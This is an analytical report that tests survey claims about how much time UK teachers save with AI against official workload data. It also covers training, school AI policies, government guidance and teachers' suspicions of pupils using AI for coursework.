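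Bett found that 41% of AI users under 35 work fewer hours thanks to AI, compared with 26% of those over 55. Younger teachers are also more likely to use AI, so the gap is wider among all teachers, at roughly 36% of under-35s and 16% of over-55s. The 26% figure is based on perhaps a hundred people, which gives it a margin of error of about nine points. But a gap in this direction is plausible, since a teacher with twenty years of old lessons to reuse has less preparation for AI to shorten.

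### How much time users think they save

Kenney also reports the weekly saving that regular users estimated, meaning those who use AI daily or weekly:

| Time saved per week | Share of regular users |
| --- | --- |
| Less than an hour | 15% |
| One hour | 20% |
| Two hours | 19% |
| More than five hours | 7% |
| Other answers | 39% |

The last row must contain people who saved three to five hours, saved nothing or didn't know. Whatever the proportions, more than half of those who gave a figure saved two hours or less.

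Teachers in English state schools work about 47 hours a week on average, so one hour is about 2% of the working week and two hours is about 4%. Spread over five days, that is 12 to 24 minutes a day, and one phone call to a parent can take 12 minutes.

American teachers have given a much higher estimate. Illingworth reports that in Gallup's 2025 survey, those who used AI weekly thought they saved an average of 5.9 hours a week, which would be 13% of a 47-hour week. Gallup converted this to six weeks over a school year, but Illingworth points out that this is correct only if a teacher works 37 hours a week. For someone who works about 50 hours, the saving is about four and a half weeks.

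Bett's answers can't produce an average anywhere near 5.9 hours. Suppose that everyone in the "other answers" row saved a full five hours, and that those who saved less than an hour saved half of one. Together, the 93% of regular users who saved five hours or less would contribute

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.39 × 5 = 2.6 hours

to the average. The remaining 7% would have to supply the other 3.3 hours, which means that each of them would have to save 47 hours a week.

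A difference this large probably comes more from the surveys' questions than from any greater benefit of AI to American teachers than to British ones. If teachers estimated the time saved on each of Gallup's nine kinds of task separately, small exaggerations would add up. Bett's lower figures are more believable because they are closer to the 49 minutes a week that NFER measured in its trial of Aila.

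### Working hours in English state schools

A yearly government survey of state schools in England is better evidence on whether teachers' working week has become shorter. The Department for Education's *Working lives of teachers and leaders* (2025) reports that 10,808 teachers and leaders answered the fourth round between 28 January and 2 May 2025. They estimated their hours in their most recent full week of term, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the census of school staff. NFER's *The school teacher workforce in England annual report 2026* (2026) calls the survey a "crucial source" on teachers' workload. The question about hours doesn't mention AI, so teachers have no reason to adjust their answers to suit their opinion of it.

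The Department for Education's *WLTL Wave 4 research report* also includes results from two older surveys, from 2016 and 2019. The averages below are in hours per week.

| | All teachers | Full-time teachers | Full-time leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 54.4 | | |
| 2019 | 49.5 | | |
| 2022 | 48.7 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| 2023 | 49.4 | 52.4 | 58.2 |
| 2024 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| 2025 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
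| 2026 | | About 50 | Over 56 |

The 2026 results came out in late November. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high, says DfE survey*, described workload as stable and put the average for full-time teachers at around 50 hours a week, barely changed from 50.1 in 2025. The article's subheading omits "full-time" and says teachers work "nearly 50 hours". Comparing that figure with the 2025 average of 46.9 hours for all teachers would wrongly suggest a three-hour increase. The figure for leaders is probably also for full-timers, since it matches the previous year's 56.5 hours.

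Opinions of workload levelled off as well. The share of teachers and leaders who found their workload acceptable was 17% in 2022 and 2023, 22% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Tes' *Just 1 in 4 teachers say workload is acceptable* (2026) reports that it was still about a quarter in 2026. This fits poorly with Bett's survey, in which the share of AI users with a lighter workload rose from 34% to 51% over much the same period. A workload can become lighter and still be unacceptable, but if AI had brought large relief to two-fifths of the profession, some of it should have shown up in the official answers.

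### Whether AI affected the average

The timing doesn't suggest that AI shortened the week. Average hours fell by 2.5 between 2023 and 2025, before the doubling of weekly use that Bett recorded between July 2025 and June 2026, and they seem to have stopped falling while it happened. The biggest drop in the series, 4.9 hours between 2016 and 2019, came before ChatGPT existed. (The department advises some caution in comparing those two years with the later ones, because the surveys chose their samples differently.)

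Some teachers were already using AI by spring 2025, so it could have contributed to the earlier fall. It is unlikely to have been the main cause. The average for all teachers fell by 1.2 hours between 2024 and 2025. Even if no teacher used AI weekly at the start of that year and 26% did at the end, each of those users would have had to cut their week by

1.2 ÷ 0.26 = 4.6 hours

to produce the whole drop. Most regular users report saving two hours or less, and only about a third of AI users report a shorter week at all.

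Changes in teachers' complaints about specific tasks also suggest that AI was not behind the improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of teachers and middle leaders who thought they spent too much time on marking fell from 43% to 38%. For lesson planning, the share fell from 44% to 41%. Teachers use AI far more for planning than for marking, so if AI had caused the improvement, complaints about planning should have fallen more. Complaints about communicating with parents did not fall (49% in 2024 and 50% in 2025), although many AI users draft letters and emails with it.

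Less time in the classroom explains part of the longer decline. Teachers taught an average of 22.6 hours a week in 2023 and 21.9 in 2025, which accounts for about 0.7 hours of the 2.5-hour fall. Flexible working also spread, from 46% of teachers and leaders in 2023 to 51% in 2025, and may have helped some people stop work earlier. A shift to part-time jobs explains little, because full-time teachers' hours fell almost as much as everyone's.

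It would be just as wrong to conclude from the flat 2026 figure that AI saves no time. Suppose that weekly use rose by 26 percentage points and that each new weekly user cut their week by an hour and a half. The national average would then fall by

0.26 × 1.5 = 0.39 hours,

or about 23 minutes. If only 35% of those users turned the saving into a shorter week, the average would fall by 8 minutes.

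The survey could easily miss a change that small. Judging by how widely the department's results spread, teachers' weekly hours have a standard deviation of about 12. With samples the size of those in 2024 and 2025, the margin of error on the change from one year to the next is

1.96 × 12 × √(1/8,099 + 1/8,539) = 0.36 hours,

or 22 minutes. Weighting widens it, while following many of the same people from year to year narrows it. Even in the optimistic case, then, the effect would be barely visible, and a press report of "around 50 hours" is too rough to reveal it.

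Other influences on working hours are also large enough to hide any time AI saves. The average rose by 0.7 hours between 2022 and 2023, and similar upward pressure in 2026 could have cancelled out the saving. Bett's wider coverage, which includes independent schools and the rest of the UK, matters less.

Individual teachers' hours change much more from year to year than the average does. Among full-time staff who responded in both 2024 and 2025, 45% worked fewer hours in 2025 and 36% worked more. Many of the AI users in Bett's survey would therefore have had a shorter week than the year before even without AI, and some may have attributed this to AI.

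Following the same people over time could provide a much better test. In 2025, 6,264 of the official survey's respondents had also taken part the year before. If researchers knew which teachers had started using AI between the two surveys, they could compare the change in those teachers' hours with everyone else's. Illingworth had not seen anyone use the survey to study AI. Teachers who take up AI might differ in other ways, but the comparison would at least start from hours they reported before they had any time savings to estimate.

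### Where the saved time goes

Bett's explanation is that other work fills the time teachers save. "The time comes back and something else fills it," Duncan Verry of Bett told Government Technology, which wrote that this happens to most AI users. Kenney similarly reported that most teachers felt other demands had taken up the hours they saved. According to Illingworth, though, nobody asked teachers how they used that time. If that is right, Bett inferred its explanation from the gap between teachers' answers on workload and on hours.

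That gap is smaller than it looks. Nearly everyone who works fewer hours because of AI probably also has a lighter workload. If so, out of every 100 AI users, 51 have a lighter workload, and 35 of those also work fewer hours. Only the other 16 have a lighter workload without working fewer hours. Most of the 55 who work the same hours noticed no change in workload either, so AI may never have saved them much time. Some may have saved ten minutes a day and not thought it worth mentioning, but "for most" is still too strong.

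Other demands on teachers have grown. In the government survey, the share of teachers and middle leaders who thought they spent too much time communicating with parents rose from 35% in 2022 to 50% in 2025. The share who thought the same about following up bad behaviour rose from 50% to 59%. AI can help by drafting emails to parents, but teachers still have to meet them. Most of both increases had happened by 2023, when few teachers used AI, so time freed by AI didn't cause them. Illingworth also cites Parkinson's law, the idea from a satirical 1955 essay that work expands to fill the time available, but doesn't treat it as proof.

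The teaching unions blame the job itself. In the National Education Union's *Working lives of teachers and leaders report shows staff overwhelmed by workload*, general secretary Daniel Kebede said of the 2025 figures that "nothing meaningful has changed" and that any improvements were minor. Hours were the lowest in the series, with the average week down by 1.2 hours. But if that fall is minor, so is the hour or two that AI saves a typical regular user, and the union has good reason not to expect AI to solve the problem.

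School leaders at a Tes webinar discussed constant changes in government policy as another reason workload stays high. This pressure seems to have eased in England, at least for senior leaders. In 2022, 67% of them thought they spent too much time responding to new policy, compared with 43% in 2025.

Teachers may also spend the time they save doing the job better. Gallup's account of its American survey mentions more detailed feedback, lessons tailored to individual pupils, emails to parents and getting home earlier. The first three are more work, as Illingworth observes, though pupils may well benefit. Gallup's list doesn't show how common each choice was. The English trials offer little support for this explanation, since independent judges found the lesson materials no better in the groups with the AI tool. Teachers could still have put the time into marking or a different class, though.

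Checking what AI produces takes time, which may be why some of the 9% report a heavier workload. Bett's published results don't show how long users spend checking. But checking is a poor explanation for why saved time doesn't shorten the week, because a teacher who reports saving an hour has probably already subtracted it. In the ChatGPT trial, preparation time, including checking, fell by 31%.

The last explanation is that schools fix much of the week in advance. In England and Wales, a head teacher can require a full-time teacher to be available for up to 1,265 hours a year, known as directed time. Illingworth argues that lessons, duties and meetings fill those hours however quickly a teacher makes a worksheet. That is true, but directed time comes to only about 32 hours a week over a 39-week school year, which leaves about 18 of a full-time teacher's 50. Teachers do much of their planning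 and marking in those 18 hours, in the evenings and at weekends, and those who finish sooner can work fewer hours.

Time saved during the school day is harder to turn into time off. A teacher who finishes planning early in a free period usually has to stay in the building, so their working week gets shorter only if they use the rest of the period for work they would otherwise have taken home. Some schools let staff take their planning time off site, which makes it easier to stop when the work is done. In 2025, 30% of teachers and leaders in primary schools had this arrangement, compared with 7% in secondary schools.

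## Training, written rules and teachers' doubts

Weekly AI use among teachers doubled in Bett's survey, but the share who said their school had adopted AI for some purpose rose by only five percentage points. Many teachers who use AI have had no training and know of no written rules. The 2025 figures here come from Bett's second survey, and most of the 2026 figures come from Bett's September post.

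| Share of teachers | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School has adopted AI | 52% | 57% |
| No AI training or support from school | 46% | 41% |
| Would feel they were cheating if they used AI for core teaching tasks | 44% | 45% |
| Expect to use AI more in the next year | 68% | 47% |
| Expect to use it much more | 15% | 3% |

### Whether schools or teachers led

In 2026, 80% of teachers used AI and 41% had received no training. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some teachers must belong to both groups:

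80% + 41% − 100% = 21%.

At least a fifth of all teachers therefore use AI without any training from their school. By the same calculation, at least 23% use it but do not report that their school has adopted it, and at least 28% use it and say their school has no policy on staff use.

Between 2024 and 2025, by contrast, the share of teachers reporting that their school had adopted AI rose by 21 points, more than the 16-point rise in monthly use. Some schools may therefore have bought licences or lifted bans first, and their teachers may have made fuller use of AI a year later. But "adopted" is vague. If a school's office drafts the newsletter with Copilot, some teachers might say the school has adopted AI, while others who don't know about it might say it hasn't.

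Interviews give a better idea of what happened inside schools. Ofsted's *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025) describes 21 early adopters in England, including schools, further education colleges and multi-academy trusts, which are groups of state schools under one management. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, did not inspect anyone for this study. After reviewing published research and talking to experts, its researchers held online interviews in the spring term of 2025 with senior leaders and the people in charge of AI.

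Most of the 21 had an "AI champion", usually a teacher with some background in technology. In many places, AI use began with this person rather than with a management plan. At one college, the specialist in online learning booked half an hour with the principal to demonstrate ChatGPT and stayed for an hour and a half. The champion then visited the departments to show staff how AI could help with their own work.

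Managers then got involved, mostly through small trials and staff working groups. One trust blocked staff from using AI tools until a group had tested several products, then launched the chosen one with a tip of the week. Two of the 21 had committees that approved new tools. At another school, senior staff imagined that the project had failed and worked out what might have caused the failure, such as children copying answers into their homework.

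Few of these leaders had planned much further ahead. One college principal told Ofsted that "anybody who’s telling you they’ve got a strategy is lying to you". Most leaders could explain why they had adopted AI, but few had decided what effect on learning or workload would count as success.

The Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, heard similar accounts from trusts. Its report, *Exploring multi-academy trust approaches to artificial intelligence* (Wielar and Andrews, 2026), draws on 20 papers and reports and on two roundtables held in late 2025 with trust leaders, their heads of digital strategy and others in the field. Wielar and Andrews found that teachers often experimented with AI before their trust set a policy. Some trusts insisted on approving every tool centrally, but many gave this up as the number of tools grew.

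One trust wrote an AI strategy but found that nobody was using it, because it had little to offer teachers of geography or PE. The trust now has separate strategies for primary and secondary schools and plans to write more for individual subjects. Participants also described senior leaders who treat AI as a "side-hustle" because they don't expect it to improve exam results or inspection grades.

Both studies suggest that managers followed teachers' lead, but neither can show how common this was. Ofsted chose places already committed to AI, and everyone it interviewed was enthusiastic about it. It acknowledges that these places do not represent most schools, and it spoke to no classroom teachers or pupils. Wielar and Andrews also heard mainly from people who run trusts or their technology. They agree with Ofsted that champions are valuable, but they cite its report, so this is partly the same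 evidence.

Ofsted's interviews also don't show that AI champions work. Ofsted interviewed only early adopters, so it would have missed schools that appointed a champion and saw no change. Testing whether champions work would require comparing schools with and without them, including schools where AI never caught on.

### Who gets training

Bett thinks that training got worse before it got better. In June 2026, Bett wrote that the proportion of teachers receiving no support rose from 34% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. But the same article explains that the 34% covered only teachers in schools that had adopted AI, while the 46% covered all teachers. In 2024, 31% of teachers worked in adopting schools and about 66% of those had received some training. If the other schools offered none, the share of all teachers with training was

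0.31 × 66% = 20%.

On that assumption, the untrained share fell from about 80% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, the opposite of what Bett wrote. Some schools that hadn't adopted AI probably ran a session on it, so 80% is an upper limit, but the untrained share is still unlikely to have risen. The further fall to 41% in 2026 is only just bigger than the margin of error, which is about four points.

Kenney reported that 61% of teachers in independent schools had received training, compared with 41% in state schools. Confusingly, 41% is also the share of all teachers who had received none. Both can be right only if a good many teachers gave some other answer. Suppose that independent schools employ one UK teacher in ten. The share with training would then be

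0.9 × 41% + 0.1 × 61% = 43%,

and with 41% untrained, 16% would be left over. That is a lot of people not to know whether their school has trained them.

Someone may instead have mistaken the untrained share of state-school teachers for the trained share. In that case, 59% of them have had training, and the gap with independent schools almost disappears. But Government Technology gives the figures the same way round as Kenney, and other research makes a gap likely. Bett's 2025 report cites the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, which found that independent-school teachers were more than twice as likely to have had formal AI training. The trust also found that 51% of independent-school teachers felt confident using AI in their role, compared with 42% of all teachers.

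Teachers who say they have had training may not have had much. In 2026, 16% of teachers got training once a year, and only 2% got it about once a term or more. Bett argues that training has a clear effect when teachers receive it, because almost half of those trained in 2024 found it helpful, though just over half did not. In 2025, teachers most often asked for practical sessions with the tools (55%), followed by examples of success from other schools (47%) and clear policies (38%).

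American schools seem to be in a similar position. According to GovTech, about half of US teachers had received some training or information about AI from someone at their school in 2024–25.

### What schools have written down

In 2026, 33% of UK teachers said their school had a policy on staff use of AI, 48% said it had none, and 19% didn't know. Among those with a policy, 18% said they understood it well, which is about 6% of all teachers. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites the same percentage from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI. The match is probably a coincidence, since the Index draws on other surveys and much of its school data is American.

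The 48% may overstate how many schools have no rules on AI. Some of the leaders Ofsted interviewed had added AI to existing policies on safeguarding, data protection or staff conduct, and Wielar and Andrews found that many larger trusts do the same. One participant described "gradually baking in decision making" about AI to everything else the trust did. A teacher at such a school could truthfully say that it has no AI policy even if the staff code of conduct has a paragraph on chatbots, though that paragraph won't guide teachers much if they haven't noticed it.

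Fewer schools have long-term plans for AI than have rules on its use. Hale (2026), in *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*, reported that almost no schools had a formal AI strategy. That fits what Ofsted heard from the early adopters, who had policies but seldom a strategy. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a school can tell staff not to paste pupils' names into ChatGPT without having a long-term plan for AI.

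### What the government advises

Schools in England can set their own rules for AI as long as they obey the law on data protection, child safety and intellectual property. The government's main statement is the Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, first published in March 2023 and last updated on 12 August 2025. Smoothwall, which sells online safety products to schools, quotes its view that teachers' use of AI has "more immediate benefits and fewer risks" than pupils' use.

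The department's training materials give more practical advice. The Department for Education (2025) recommends that all staff take its module on safe use, which it last updated on 19 May 2026. The training videos, transcribed in *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (Department for Education, 2026), cover the main risks, checking what AI produces, data protection, and academic integrity.

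The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* lists tasks for which staff can use AI as a starting point, including lesson plans, quizzes, revision activities, timetables and messages to parents. Under the guidance, staff should ask their data protection officer or IT lead what their school allows. So the most common ways teachers use AI are also ones the government suggests, at least in England.

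School leaders have a separate pack, in which the Department for Education explains how to audit current use and plan for more. When an earlier version came out in June 2025, it described an AI "vision" as essential, according to Schools Week's *Two in five teachers feel they’re ‘cheating’ when using AI*. Inspectors put little pressure on schools to write one. Ofsted does not evaluate AI as a separate matter, though inspectors can consider its effects when they come across it. Third Space Learning's *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education* points out that the inspection toolkit reissued for September 2026 doesn't mention AI at all. (Third Space Learning sells an AI maths tutor to schools.)

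School leaders still want more help. MPs on the Commons education committee heard in September that schools were struggling to respond to the growth of AI, according to Tes' *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Schools probably lack clear answers more than they lack documents. The Sutton Trust had complained in 2025 that the guidance relied too heavily on the judgement of school staff. "Check with your IT lead" is a good example, because it leaves the IT lead to find the answer.

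Ministers have recently paid more attention to products and pupils. The department's proposals of 10 November cover AI tutors, platforms for special needs and the databases schools run on, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). A week later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported minister Paul Waugh's answer to a Conservative question on potential harm in schools. Waugh probably meant use by pupils, since a ban on chatbots for staff would contradict the department's own training.

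### Why AI still feels like cheating

The share of teachers who would feel they were cheating if they used AI for core teaching tasks barely moved between 2025 and 2026, although far more of them were using it. Some of the 45% don't use AI and were imagining how they would feel. But only 20% of teachers are non-users, so even if all of them gave this answer, the other 25% must be users. That makes at least

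25 ÷ 80 = 31%

of the teachers who use AI.

Guilt clearly doesn't stop many teachers from using AI, but it may affect what they use it for, because they may define "core teaching tasks" differently. One teacher might take the phrase to mean marking and explaining, while another might include any lesson planning. A teacher might happily draft letters with AI but feel guilty about using it to plan a lesson.

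Bett says teachers feel guilty about using AI because they don't know what their school allows, so clear rules would help. This is plausible for teachers who worry about getting into trouble, but Bett's public summaries don't test it by comparing teachers who have a policy with those who don't. In 2025, 44% also felt that they weren't doing their job properly when they used AI. Being allowed to generate a worksheet doesn't stop a teacher from believing that writing it is part of the job.

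In the same survey, 49% of teachers who used AI also said they felt less stressed and 34% felt empowered, while only 10% felt overwhelmed. Many must have felt both relieved and guilty, as people often do when they find a quicker way to do something they used to take pride in.

### Why fewer teachers expect to use AI more

The share of teachers who expect to use AI more fell from 68% to 47%, and the share who expect to use it much more fell from 15% to 3%. Both falls are far too large to be due to chance.

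The question was about how much teachers expected to use AI, though Bett describes this as cooling confidence and Duncan Verry said that teachers had stopped expecting so much of AI. A teacher who makes every worksheet with AI and is delighted with the results might well expect to use it about as much next year.

The alternative reading is that teachers have less room to increase their use once most of them are regular users. Weekly use rose from 26% to 52%, and weekly users presumably have less reason to plan an increase than people who have hardly started. Whether this could explain the whole fall is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a fixed share *w* of weekly users and a fixed share *r* of the rest expected to use AI more in both years. Then

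0.26*w* + 0.74*r* = 0.68 and 0.52*w* + 0.48*r* = 0.47,

which gives *w* = 8% and *r* = 89%. These numbers are hard to believe. Nearly nine in ten of the less frequent users would have had to plan an increase in 2025, when a third of all teachers had never used AI and 36% thought its drawbacks in education outweighed its benefits. With a more realistic 50% for weekly users, *r* would be 74% in 2025, and the overall figure would have fallen only to 62% in 2026.

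But the group of teachers who were not weekly users had also changed by 2026. Those most willing to try AI had mostly done so, leaving a more reluctant group whose expectations would be lower even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. This could explain a good part of the remaining fall, especially the drop from 15% to 3%, since daily users can't expect a big increase as easily as beginners can.

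Disappointment fits less well with the rest of the survey, because AI users were more likely than in 2025 to report a lighter workload. Their hours mostly hadn't fallen, which may have disappointed some of them, but disillusioned users would be unlikely to give AI more credit than before.

Third Space Learning cites Teacher Tapp polling from April 2026 in which only one in five teachers had planned their latest lesson with AI, though that was up from 14% the previous autumn. Many regular users could use AI for far more lessons but apparently don't intend to. Most likely, they have found the jobs for which AI is useful and don't feel the need to use it for more, while outright disappointment is probably a smaller reason. Bett could test this by splitting the answers by how often people use AI. If weekly users in 2026 were much less likely to expect an increase than weekly users in 2025, enthusiasm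 has cooled.

### Suspicion of pupils, and what to do about coursework

Teachers worry more about pupils' use of AI than about their own. Among secondary teachers, 71% think AI has made it easier for pupils to cheat and get away with it. In the four weeks before the 2026 survey, 57% of them had suspected at least one pupil of handing in work done with AI without permission, compared with 9% of primary teachers. Over the past year, 76% of secondary teachers who mark work thought they had graded something AI had written.

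None of this measures how many pupils cheat. To begin with, one suspect is enough for a teacher to count. Suppose that a secondary teacher has 150 pupils and that suspicion falls on them at random. If each pupil had a 0.56% chance of arousing suspicion over the four weeks, the share of teachers with at least one suspect would be

1 − (1 − 0.0056)¹⁵⁰ = 57%.

That is about one pupil in 180. Suspicions probably cluster in certain subjects and classes, which would make the true rate somewhat higher. Secondary teachers also teach more pupils, which explains much of the gap between the phases. For primary teachers with a class of 30, the published 9% implies about one suspected pupil in every 320. The rate per pupil in secondary schools is therefore less than twice as high, although teachers there are six times as likely to suspect at least one pupil.

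Suspicions can also be wrong. A weak writer who suddenly produces a fluent essay may have used a chatbot, had help from a parent or worked hard. Teachers will not suspect a pupil who uses AI carefully. The phrase "without permission" is also unclear where a school has no rules for pupils. In Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*, a product head calls appropriate use "still a grey area for students".

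Pupils' own answers suggest that copying is fairly common but not growing quickly. Third Space Learning cites surveys by the National Literacy Trust, a charity. The share of 13- to 18-year-olds who admitted "just copying" AI's answers for homework rose from 20.9% in 2024 to 25.1% in 2025. Over the same period, the share using generative AI fell from 77.1% to 66.5%. If the copying figures are shares of AI users, about 16% of all pupils admitted copying in 2024 and 17% in 2025. Some who copied may not have admitted it, and homework matters less than coursework that counts towards a qualification.

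Teachers are split over what to do about extended writing that pupils complete as coursework:

| Preferred change | Share of all teachers |
| --- | --- |
| Keep it, with better software to detect AI | 30% |
| Replace it with supervised writing in class | 29% |
| Drop it altogether | 9% |
| Keep it as it is | 4% |
| No preference among these | 28% |

Altogether, 38% would replace or drop coursework and 34% would keep it in some form, a difference well within the margin of error. Third Space Learning reports that the government's review of curriculum and assessment favoured exams over coursework. In a Schools Week opinion piece, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves*, Whittaker (2026) warns that pupils may gain a grade in the short term but be left with a longer-term gap.

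The most popular option works only if the detection software rarely makes mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in a hundred, a teacher with 150 honest pupils would have one or two false accusations to sort out for each essay set. Supervised writing avoids that problem, but it takes up lesson time and gives pupils less chance to research and redraft, which is much of the point of coursework.
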